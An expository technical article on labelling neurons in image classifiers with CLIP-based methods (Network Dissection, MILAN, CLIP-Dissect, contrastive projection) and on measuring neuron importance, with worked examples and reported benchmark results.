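# Labelling neurons in vision models with vision-language scores and ranking concepts by Shapley value

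## What it means to name a neuron and to measure its importance

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "bicycle" or "teapot". It computes these scores through layers of intermediate numbers, whose meanings are determined by training rather than chosen by engineers. Some explanation methods label the units, or neurons, that produce these numbers with words, then estimate how much each unit contributed to a prediction. The result is an explanation such as "the network predicted *fish* mostly because of its *fin* neuron". This requires measuring both how well "fin" describes the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to the prediction, and neither measurement implies the other.

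### Neurons, channels and layers

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid of values called an activation map, with one value per position and high values where the local pattern matches the filter. A filter and its map make up one channel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), a method for labelling neurons, follows earlier work in calling such a channel a "neuron". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which a unit may be any function that turns the network's input into a single number, including a weighted combination of neurons.

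Many of the experiments use ResNet-50, one of the networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced. Its last convolutional block produces 2,048 channels, each with a map of 7 × 7 positions. The network then averages every map, which leaves 2,048 numbers, the penultimate layer. A final layer combines them into 1,000 class scores, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Write $A_k(x,p)$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $p$ on image $x$. The penultimate activation and the score of class $c$ are then

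$$a_k(x)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{p}A_k(x,p),\qquad y_c(x)=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{2048}W_{ck}\,a_k(x),$$

where $W_{ck}$ is the learned weight from neuron $k$ to class $c$ and $b_c$ a constant. The neurons of the final layer come with names, since each stands for a class. Those of the penultimate layer, and of every layer before it, do not.

The running example is a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, which the classifier labels correctly. Suppose one channel has the value 10 at the two positions where a fin appears and 0 at the other 47, for an average of about 0.41. A second channel with the value 0.5 everywhere ranks higher by average, even though its maximum is far lower. In the penultimate layer the average is the natural choice, because it is the number the final layer receives. In earlier layers the analyst has to choose how to summarize the map. Oikarinen and Weng use the average there too,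 but their method accepts any function that reduces a map to one number.

Labelling a neuron also requires a probing set and a concept set. The probing set is the images run through the network to see what each neuron responds to. The concept set is the words or phrases that can serve as labels. In the earliest automatic method, the two sets could not be separated.

### From labelled pixels to captions

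In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron as a detector that outlines some concept in an image, and looked for the concept it outlined best. They assembled a dataset called Broden from several existing collections, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. People had labelled most of these pixel by pixel, but scenes and textures had one label for the whole image.

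The matching goes as follows. For neuron $k$, find the threshold $T_k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image by interpolation, and keep the region at or above $T_k$ as a mask $M_k(x)$. Then compare it with the human mask $L_c(x)$ for concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

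This ratio, the intersection over union, is the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number covered by at least one of them. If a neuron's mask covers 100 pixels, the "fish" mask covers 150, and 50 lie in both, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector when its score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the label with the highest score.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low enough to let through neurons whose regions match the concept poorly, but a neuron with low overlap can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in a scene classifier that matched "airplane" with a score of only 0.09. A simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

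The 2017 experiments are evidence against an older doubt, that single neurons may be no more meaningful than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though a compensating rotation afterwards would keep the network's output exactly the same. Human raters also accepted 71% of the method's labels in the deepest convolutional layer examined, against 37% in the first. Both acceptance rates cover only neurons for which people had already agreed on an interpretation.

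The method could only assign labels from its dataset, Broden. A neuron that responded to anything else would either score badly or receive the label of a related concept, and adding a concept meant drawing masks for it. The 2020 version replaced the human-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, which extended the list to 1,825 concepts. People still had to label pixels to train that model, and the list of concepts was still fixed.

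MILAN, the procedure of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), dropped the list and generated descriptions instead. It represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask over the active region of each. Human annotators described what such regions had in common, three people for each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, and a captioning model learned to imitate them. For a new neuron with image set $E$, MILAN searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

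$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d).$$

The first term rewards descriptions that a person would probably give for these regions, and the second penalises descriptions that people give for almost any neuron. As an invented example, suppose "an object" has probability 0.2 both for this neuron and in general, while "grass near animals" has probability 0.05 for this neuron and 0.001 in general. With $\lambda=1$, the specific phrase scores higher because it is 50 times more likely for this neuron than in general. With $\lambda=0.2$, which MILAN's experiments use to avoid ungrammatical text, the vague phrase scores higher.

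On a held-out ResNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN's descriptions agreed with human ones better than Network Dissection's, scoring 0.35 against 0.25 on a measure of textual similarity. The agreement is still modest, and MILAN makes errors common in captioning models. On unfamiliar images, it mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, or described the background and ignored the masked region. It also needs its own expensive annotations, which Oikarinen and Weng regard as its main handicap on images unlike those the annotators saw.

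### CLIP and cosine similarity

A model trained for another purpose made these special annotations unnecessary. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained CLIP on them. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector in the same space. The similarity of image vector $I$ and text vector $T$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

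$$\cos(I,T)=\frac{I\cdot T}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With two-dimensional vectors for illustration, an image at (0.6, 0.8) has similarity 0.96 to a text at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to a text at (1, 0).

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs. CLIP computes the similarity of every image to every text in the batch, $N^2$ values in all, and adjusts both encoders to raise the $N$ values that belong to true pairs and lower the other $N^2-N$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each step set 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion false ones. For image $i$ the quantity to minimise is

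$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(I_i,T_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\cos(I_i,T_j)/\tau)},$$

with a matching term for each text. The number $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how sharply differences in similarity count.

According to the formula, the similarity is high when a text is more likely than other texts to accompany the image. Adding the same constant to all similarities would leave the loss unchanged, so a value of 0.25 means little by itself and is informative only when compared with the values for other texts or images. The similarity also depends on what people write in captions. People who post a picture of an angler write about the fish, the lake or the trip, and seldom about wet reflections, though a neuron may well respond to those.

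CLIP classifies an image by embedding it along with a list of class names and choosing the name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without using any of the 1.28 million examples it was trained on. Neuron labelling applies the same operation to the images that activate a neuron, choosing the word that best matches them. The probing set then needs no labels, and the concept set can be any list of text. Oikarinen and Weng use the 20,000 most common English words in most of their experiments.

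Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINE* that a predefined list of concepts often lacks the right one, so their method has a language model propose new ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a vision-language model to generate candidate labels and a CLIP-based encoder to choose among them. In both methods, the only information the scoring model and the language model receive about a neuron comes from its activations.

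### What a neuron responds to and what it does

We can ask three things about a neuron's response to the angler's photograph: what the neuron responds to, where in the picture it found that, and how much it changed the "fish" score. Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024) call these the "what", the "where" and the "why" in *WWW*, a framework that combines CLIP-based labels with importance scores. The activation map shows the "where", but only coarsely. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 7 × 7 map has one value for every 32 × 32 block of pixels. The word "why" overstates the third measurement, which gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the score but no reason for it.

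The first and third questions concern different halves of the network, which Oikarinen and colleagues split at the neuron's layer. An input-side explanation approximates the function from image to activation, $x\mapsto a_k(x)$. An output-side explanation approximates the function from activation to output, which gives the network's output when neuron $k$ is set to some value $z$ and the other neurons keep their values for this image. They hold that an ideal explanation covers both functions, possibly in different words. A label based on highly activating images covers only the input side.

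In the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 the second function is simple enough to compute by hand. Each neuron adds $W_{ck}a_k$ to the score of class $c$, and setting it to zero removes exactly that amount. With invented values for the angler's photograph:

| Neuron's label | Activation | Weight to "fish" | Contribution to the "fish" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fin | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| water | 2.0 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
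| hand | 1.8 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The "water" neuron is the most active but hardly matters, while the "hand" neuron is nearly as active but counts against the correct answer. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in real networks. Borrowing terms from neuroscience, they distinguish a unit's receptive field, which is what it is sensitive to, from its projective field, which is its effect on later computation. Activations reveal only the receptive field. Across the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, contributions in ResNet-50 were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every layer they examined, and some highly active units inhibited the output.

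The gap can affect the label itself. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that activates on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. Only the two facts together suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the paper's tests, descriptions based on activating inputs generally predicted what triggers a feature better than descriptions based on its effects did, but they predicted its effects less well. *From Input to Output* (2026), also about language models, finds the greatest difficulty in the middle layers, where neither the activating inputs nor a projection of the feature onto the vocabulary reliably describes its effect.

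In 2020, Bau and colleagues measured the importance of units in a scene classifier's last convolutional layer by setting them to zero and testing how well the network could still tell ski resorts from other scenes. Removing the four most important of 512 units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes barely changed. This is good evidence that these units matter for identifying ski resorts, and their labels make sense. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the "snow" unit as a snow detector, because removing the unit also removes its responses to anything other than snow.

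Removing neurons one at a time also gives results that depend on the order of removal, because the effect of a neuron before the last layer depends on which others are active. The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging a neuron's marginal contribution over all orders in which the neurons could be added.

### The procedure from start to finish

Applied to the angler's photograph, the whole procedure runs like this:

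1. Choose a layer, here the 2,048 neurons of the penultimate layer of ResNet-50.
2. Run the probing set through the network and record each neuron's activation on every image.
3. For each neuron, pick representative images, usually those that activate it most. Suppose that for one neuron they show fins.
4. Compare these images with the concept set in CLIP's space and keep the best word, "fin". Some methods compare the neuron's activations over the whole probing set instead.
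5. Test the label on images that played no part in choosing it.
6. Give the network the angler's photograph and compute each neuron's contribution to the "fish" score, by the Shapley value or a cheaper substitute.
7. Rank the neurons, attach their labels, and lay their activation maps over the photograph to show where each one responded.

Steps 1 to 5 happen once per network, and steps 6 and 7 once per picture. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, keep the same division, with one vector in CLIP's space for each neuron and separate relevance scores for each prediction. Only the neuron's index connects the two parts. If the "fin" neuron also responds to fingers, step 6 may assign it importance because of the angler's hand, and step 7 will still print "fin".

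## Choosing the images that stand for a neuron

A neuron's label can only describe what its representative images show. The analyst has to choose these images before comparing them with words, by reducing each image's activation map to a number, ranking the images by that number and deciding how many to keep.

### From a map to a number

The mean and the maximum can rank the same images differently. On the angler's photograph, the fin channel had the value 10 at two positions and 0 at the other 47. Suppose that on a picture of a shoal it has the value 3 at 30 positions and 0 elsewhere. The shoal has the higher mean (1.84 against 0.41), but the angler's photograph has the higher maximum (10 against 3). Ranking by the mean favours images that the pattern fills, so images with strong responses to small objects rank low. Ranking by the maximum moves those images up, but it doesn't account for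 how far a response extends, and a single stray value can put an image at the top.

Cropping can give a small feature more weight in a channel's mean. If a crop keeps a quarter of the angler's photograph and enlarges it to full size, the fin covers about eight positions instead of two. If the channel responds to the larger fin as before, its mean rises from 0.41 to 1.63. The crop's CLIP vector also reflects mostly the fin, whereas the whole picture's vector also reflects the angler and the lake. In WWW, Ahn and colleagues therefore collect two samples for each neuron, 40 whole images for its major concepts and 40 crops for its minor ones. According to *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating neuron labels, the 2023 labelling method FALCON also works from crops and matches them with captions. However, cropping removes context, so a neuron that responds to fins only beside water may not respond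 to the crop.

### A fixed number, a quantile or a threshold

Most methods keep the same number of images for every neuron. MILAN keeps 15, WWW keeps 40, and CLIP-Dissect keeps 100 and weights each one. The suitable number depends on the probing set. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so if a neuron responds to only one class, a sample of 80 must include at least 30 images from other classes. This is consistent with a test by Ahn and colleagues, in which labels matched the class names less well with 80 images than with a moderate number. A single image also did badly, because it contains dozens of things unrelated to the neuron.

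*Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports a similar decline on ResNet-50. When the sample grew from 30 to 100 images, the score of SemanticLens, which averages the images' CLIP vectors, fell by 14%, while CLIP-Dissect's fell by only 5%. The paper's explanation is that methods which give more weight to strongly activating images are less affected by the weak ones.

Taking a top quantile of the images selects the same number for every neuron. The top 0.2% of 50,000 images, for example, is always 100. Network Dissection's quantile applies to positions within images, so the number of images can vary between neurons. With 50,000 images of 49 positions each, the top 0.5% is 12,250 positions. These could come from as few as 250 images, if the neuron responds across the whole picture, or from as many as 12,250, if each image contributes one position.

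Medical images make a fixed number harder to defend, because some diseases are much rarer than others. If the probing set has 20 X-rays of a rare disease, at least half of a sample of 40 shows something else. Kim, Ahn and Kim (2024), in *Mask-Free Neuron Concept Annotation for Interpreting Neural Networks in Medical Domain*, therefore set a separate threshold for each neuron. Their method, MAMMI, labels the neurons of a chest X-ray classifier. It keeps every image whose activation exceeds

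$$\tau=\max(a)-(1-\alpha)\,\bigl(\max(a)-\min(a)\bigr),$$

where the maximum and minimum run over the probing set. With $\alpha=0.93$, the value they use, the sample consists of the images in the top 7% of the neuron's range. The size of the sample then depends on how the activations are distributed, as these invented neurons show:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron A with one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
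| Lowest activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest activation | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Threshold | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Images between 9.3 and 10 | 60 | 5 | 59 |
| Images kept | 60 | 5 | 1 |

Neuron A responds almost equally to 60 images, and the formula keeps them all. Neuron B has the same range but only five images near the top, so the formula keeps five. In the last column, one of neuron A's 60 images has the value 20, perhaps because of a scanning artefact. This doubles the threshold, so the other 59 images drop out even though the neuron's responses to them haven't changed. If a fixed number of images were kept instead, the outlier would take up only one of the 40 places. The formula sets no minimum sample size, whereas FALCON labels a neuron only if it has more than ten highly activating images.

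Kim and colleagues compared choosing images by their threshold with choosing a fixed number, and measured how similar the final layer's labels were to the names of the diseases. With the threshold, similarity rose from 0.8495 ± 0.026 to 0.8599 ± 0.024 in CLIP's text space, and from 0.5107 ± 0.085 to 0.5290 ± 0.084 with a separate sentence encoder. Both gains are less than half the reported error, and Kim and colleagues call the improvement "marginal". Since both rules were used to label the same neurons, a paired test might still have found a consistent difference, but the paper does not include such a test.

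In the penultimate layer, the number of distinct labels rose from 65 to 96. This larger gain is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right labels there. The labels may be more specific, but very small samples could also make them more varied, since a label based on two or three images picks up their accidental features.

Another objection appears in the conference's published reviews, where one reviewer pointed out that Kim and colleagues had chosen $\alpha$ by the same cosine score that they then used to judge the labels. They replied that they had also used other scores. Those scores also compare the labels with the disease names, so they share the assumption that troubled the reviewer, that each neuron detects what people expect it to.

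### Responses below the top

The picture that an analyst wants to explain will seldom be among a neuron's top 40. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image. Then they ranked the images by mean activation and added up the absolute changes from the top down. The table gives the average share of a neuron's total effect:

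| Images included | First convolution | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top half | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 100 images are 0.2% of the total and account for 1.5% of the effect, so each has, on average, seven to eight times the effect of an average image. The other images still account for nearly all of the effect because there are so many more of them. The measure adds up absolute changes, so many small changes can outweigh a few decisive ones, and the result does not imply that every image deserves equal attention.

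A label based only on a neuron's top images may not fit its weaker responses, which can be to different things. In the last block of ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Its top images would give it a label such as "snow", which would be wrong when it responds to a dog on a lawn. Neuron 140 responds to different types of bird at different activation levels, so a general label such as "bird" would suit it, while the name of the species in its top images would be too narrow.

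### Neurons that respond to an absence

Top images are also a poor guide when a neuron fires partly because something is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can produce such a neuron by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with a positive input, such as another concept or a constant.

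A small example shows how a label based on the top-activating patches can mislead. A two-layer network was trained to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that do not. Its output for "no green pixel" has a positive weight on a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight on one that responds to green. Red and blue pixels activate this output most, so a label based on its top patches would name those colours. Green, the only colour that distinguishes the two classes, appears in the patches that activate the output least.

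To test networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. They pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. Random patches served as a control, since any pasted patch makes an image look unnatural. The averages over all channels were:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
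|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the channel's most activating patches | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the channel's least activating patches | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. The effect was much smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50. The experimenters selected these patches for their low activations, so some drop was expected, but it is informative that the suppression carries over to other images. The definition is also broad, because any decrease counts. The result shows that suppression is common, but not that almost every channel specialises in detecting an absence.

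An older method describes neurons by logical combinations such as "water and not blue", but its "not" does not show that a concept suppresses the neuron. It means only that the neuron's active regions do not overlap with the concept in the probing images, which can happen without any suppression. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that followed "not", activations fell no further than with random patches.

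The suppressing concept often belonged to a similar class. One channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responded most to patches from that breed and least to patches from Leonbergers, another dog breed. "Border Collie" would be a fair label for the channel's top images, but it would omit the suppression by Leonberger patches, which also helps the channel separate the two breeds. The evidence for this pattern is visual inspection of examples, with no count of how often it occurs.

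Ignoring absences can also leave a bias in place. In an experiment on skin lesions, Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They trained one network with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign. When they moved the patches to the malignant test images, this network correctly classified only 17% of the malignant lesions, apparently because it still used a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Also penalising the use of a missing patch raised the figure to 43%. On images without patches, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, equal to that of a network trained without the bias.

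The proposed remedy for labelling is to inspect the least activating inputs as well as the most activating ones. The analyst has to record the neuron's values before the activation function is applied. ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative value into zero, so an image that suppresses the neuron would look the same as an irrelevant one.

### Contrastive images

Images with low activations can also correct a label that names something incidental. If most pictures of spider webs contain a spider, the top images of a web neuron will suggest "spider". A picture of a spider without a web, to which the neuron hardly responds, shows that this label is wrong. FALCON used low-activation images to delete candidate words, but deletion removes a word entirely even when it is partly right.

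*Contrastive Semantic Projection* pairs each top image with a contrastive one: the most similar image in CLIP's space among those that activate the neuron below its mean. With both image vectors scaled to length 1, it then removes from the top image's vector $\phi^+$ some or all of what lies in the direction of the contrastive image's vector $\phi^-$:

$$v=\phi^+-\gamma\,\langle\phi^+,\phi^-\rangle\,\phi^-.$$

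$\gamma$ runs from 0, which removes nothing, to 1, which removes the shared direction completely. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for "web" and the second for "spider". A top image at (0.6, 0.8) is closer to "spider". Its contrastive partner, a spider with no web, is at (0, 1). Their inner product is 0.8, so $\gamma=0.5$ gives (0.6, 0.4) and $\gamma=1$ gives (0.6, 0), both of which are closer to "web". The method adds up the resulting vectors over all the pairs, weighted by activation, and picks the text with the highest inner product with the sum. On a real neuron, it chose "spider web" where methods without contrastive images chose "spider" or "garden spider".

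The main test used 30 pairs for each of 200 neurons per network. It generated images from each label and measured how strongly they activated the neuron, as a percentage of the neuron's highest activation on the probing set. On ResNet-50, the new method averaged 34.4%, compared with 28.2% for SemanticLens, which it extends, with standard errors of about 1.9 points. CLIP-Dissect reached 31.1%. Subtracting the average contrastive vector from the average top vector gave only 28.4%, so the benefit depends on how the method uses the contrastive images.

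The improvement was much smaller on a test that correlates a neuron's activations with the presence of the labelled concept across real images. The average correlation over four models rose from 23.3% to 24.2%, while Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the whole activation range, reached 27.6%. Contrastive images help separate a neuron's concept from other things that appear with it in the top images, but they show little about what the neuron does at moderate activations.

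Contrastive images also helped a vision-language model propose candidate labels. The model produced 390 distinct labels in 600 proposals when it saw only the top images, and 529 when it also saw contrastive images. Adding the candidates proposed with contrastive images to the word list raised the ResNet-50 score from 34.4% to 41.2%. Candidates proposed from top images alone raised it to 39.1%, so most of the gain came from having a richer list.

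Removing too much also causes errors. One unit responded to elephants, and its contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat. Full projection removed the animal content, so the best label was "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, the best label was "African elephant".

The same problem affected the paper's medical case, a model for detecting melanoma. The neurons here were 64 units of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Skin images look alike, and the top and contrastive sets had an average CLIP similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, full projection shortens the vector to 0.28 times its original length, and the direction of what remains depends on small differences between nearly identical images. With only the eight diagnoses as possible labels, full projection had a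 correlation score of 12.2%, compared with 18.3% for SemanticLens and 21.5% for CLIP-Dissect.

Generating candidates with contrastive images raised full projection to 21.6% and half projection to 25.3%, the best result in the comparison. CLIP-Dissect scored 22.9% with the same candidates, and since the standard errors were about 2.2 points, half projection's 2.4-point lead is weak evidence that it is better. In one case where the method worked, a unit's top images were all close-ups made with the same imaging technique, and several methods labelled the unit "trichoscopic close-up". The contrastive images were close-ups of the same kind, and only the contrastive projection produced the label "longitudinal nail streaks".

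## Matching activation patterns to words with CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect measures how strongly a neuron responds to each image in a probing set, and uses CLIP to score how similar each image is to each candidate word. It labels the neuron with the word whose similarity scores best match the neuron's responses across the images. The label depends a lot on how the analyst defines a match, and the published version weights the top images far more heavily than one would expect from its settings.

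### The three steps

In the first step, Oikarinen and Weng run $N$ probing images through CLIP's image encoder and $M$ words through its text encoder. They then build a matrix $P$ with one row per image and one column per word,

$$P_{im}=I_i\cdot T_m .$$

The released code first scales all vectors to length 1, so each entry of $P$ is a cosine similarity. In the second step, the network under study processes the same images, and the values of neuron $k$ form its activation vector $q_k=(a_k(x_1),\dots,a_k(x_N))$. The third step compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring word.

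Each image passes through CLIP and the network only once, and the rest is arithmetic on stored numbers. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds on one graphics processor, while MILAN took about 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. To try a different word list, the analyst only has to encode the new words and repeat the third step.

### Four matching functions

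A toy case with three images and two words shows how the candidates for the third step differ. The neuron responds to fish, and the third image is a lake with no fish.

| Image | Activation | Similarity to "fin" | Similarity to "water" | Probability of "fin" | Probability of "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | 9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Perch | 6 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Lake | 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

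**Cosine similarity** compares the activation vector with a word's column. Here it gives 0.97 for "fin" and 0.82 for "water". It works in this small example but poorly on real data. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron, which are most of them. CLIP similarities are also mostly positive and vary little between images, so all the columns point in similar directions. Oikarinen and Weng's code has another option that subtracts each vector's mean and cubes the result, so a deviation twice as large counts eight times as much.

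**Rank reorder** compares orderings. It rearranges the neuron's activations into the order of the word's CLIP similarities and measures how far the result $q_k'$ lies from the original:

$$-\lVert q_k'-q_k\rVert_p .$$

"Fin" gives the three images the same order as the neuron does, so its distance is 0. "Water" reverses the order, which turns (9, 6, 2) into (2, 6, 9). With $p=3$, the value in the paper, its distance is about 8.8. The calculation uses only the top 5% of images.

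**WPMI**, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, has the same form as MILAN's criterion. MILAN trains two models to estimate the probabilities in it, whereas CLIP-Dissect computes them from $P$. A softmax over the word list turns each row into probabilities,

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{\exp(aP_{im})}{\sum_j \exp(aP_{ij})},$$

where the constant $a$, which the paper calls a temperature, controls how sharply the words compete. The last two columns of the toy table use $a=10$. For a set $B_k$ of representative images, the score is

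$$\sum_{x_i\in B_k}\log p(t_m\mid x_i)-\lambda\log p(t_m).$$

Because the softmax denominator is the same for every word, the first term ranks words by their total CLIP similarity to the images in $B_k$, much as WWW does with its average.

WPMI needs a fixed set of images, and the choice of images can determine the label. If $B_k$ contains the trout and the perch, the product of probabilities is 0.36 for "fin" and 0.16 for "water". Adding the lake changes these to 0.04 and 0.14, so "water" has the higher product even without the second term. Oikarinen and Weng use the top 28 images with $a=2$ and $\lambda=0.6$.

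### From WPMI to SoftWPMI

**SoftWPMI** is their answer to the uncertainty over which images belong in the set. Suppose image $x_i$ belongs to $B_k$ with probability $\pi_{ki}$. If it belongs, it multiplies the product by $p(t_m\mid x_i)$, and if it does not, it multiplies it by 1. The expected factor is

$$\pi_{ki}\,p(t_m\mid x_i)+(1-\pi_{ki})=1+\pi_{ki}\bigl(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\bigr).$$

If the memberships are independent, the expected product is the product of these expected factors:

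$$E_{km}=\prod_i\Bigl[1+\pi_{ki}\bigl(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Setting every $\pi_{ki}$ to 0 or 1 gives WPMI's product again. The independence assumption is convenient but unrealistic, since two pictures of trout will usually either both belong to a neuron's set or both be outside it.

For the general probability of a word, Oikarinen and Weng average $E_{jm}$ over all neurons $j$ in the layer $C$. The full score is then

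$$s_{km}=\log E_{km}-\lambda\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}E_{jm}\Bigr).$$

In the toy case, let the trout, the perch and the lake have memberships of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which are further apart than the real settings. The expected product is 0.66 × 0.74 × 0.82 = 0.41 for "fin" and 0.44 × 0.66 × 0.98 = 0.28 for "water". The lake now counts for little, and "fin" wins. Now suppose that the layer has one other neuron, which prefers the same images in the opposite order:

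| | First neuron | Second neuron | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected product, "fin" | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Expected product, "water" | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Score of "fin", $\lambda=1$ | +0.39 | −0.65 | |
| Score of "water", $\lambda=1$ | −0.34 | +0.26 | |

The second term compares each neuron with the rest of its layer. If a word such as "photo" suits the images of every neuron equally well, its expected product equals the layer average, and with $\lambda=1$ its score is 0, however high the product is. This comparison also makes a neuron's label depend on the other neurons in the layer. With $\lambda=1$, running the method on a single neuron would give every word a score of 0.

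The paper's settings are $a=10$ and $\lambda=1$. Membership falls linearly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is 0 for all the others. Because membership stays below 1, there is a limit to how much one mismatching image can lower the score. An image's term in SoftWPMI cannot fall below $\log(1-\pi_{ki})$, which is $\log 0.002\approx-6.2$ at the top rank and $\log 0.03\approx-3.5$ at the hundredth, whereas in WPMI the logarithm of a probability near zero can be arbitrarily low.

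With a long word list, these floors affect nearly every image. If 20,000 words share the probability, a typical word gets 0.00005. A word whose similarity is higher by 0.1 gets 2.7 times as much, or about 0.00014, which is still far below the top image's floor of 0.002. This advantage raises the word's score by 0.041 if it occurs on the top image, but by only 0.0028 on the hundredth. The top image therefore counts about 15 times as much as the hundredth, although their memberships, 0.998 and 0.97, are nearly equal.

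The memberships depend only on rank, so SoftWPMI makes the edge of the set gradual but does not adapt its size to the neuron.

### Results on neurons with known classes

To compare the four functions, Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 neurons in the final layer of ResNet-50, using the names of the ImageNet classes as the word list. They counted a label as correct if it was the name of the neuron's class.

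| Probing images | Cosine | Rank reorder | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 36.3% | 23.8% | 46.2% |
| Broden | 5.7% | 57.5% | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation | 15.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation and Broden | 11.4% | 89.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% |
| Average | 10.4% | 68.4% | 61.2% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI is largest with CIFAR-100 and Broden, whose images fit the classes less well. The lead nearly disappears when the 20,000 common words replace the class names. The average similarity between label and class name, measured with a sentence encoder, was then 0.453 for SoftWPMI and 0.448 for WPMI, and WPMI was slightly ahead on ImageNet validation images. Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's settings using its results on this same layer, so its figures do not come from an independent test. Training does not tie hidden neurons to named classes,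 so success on the final layer is limited evidence about them.

The comparison with Network Dissection used a scene classifier and Broden's images and concepts. Of the 267 scene classes that Broden includes, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58.1% and Network Dissection 43.8%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's human labels.

Cosine similarity did much better in a later comparison by Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested how well various measures separate right from wrong explanations of neurons with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine 0.87 and WPMI 0.80. They took concept values from labels or from a model's estimates of them, which probably differ more sharply between images than raw CLIP similarities do. That would explain why cosine did better. They still warn that cosine is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

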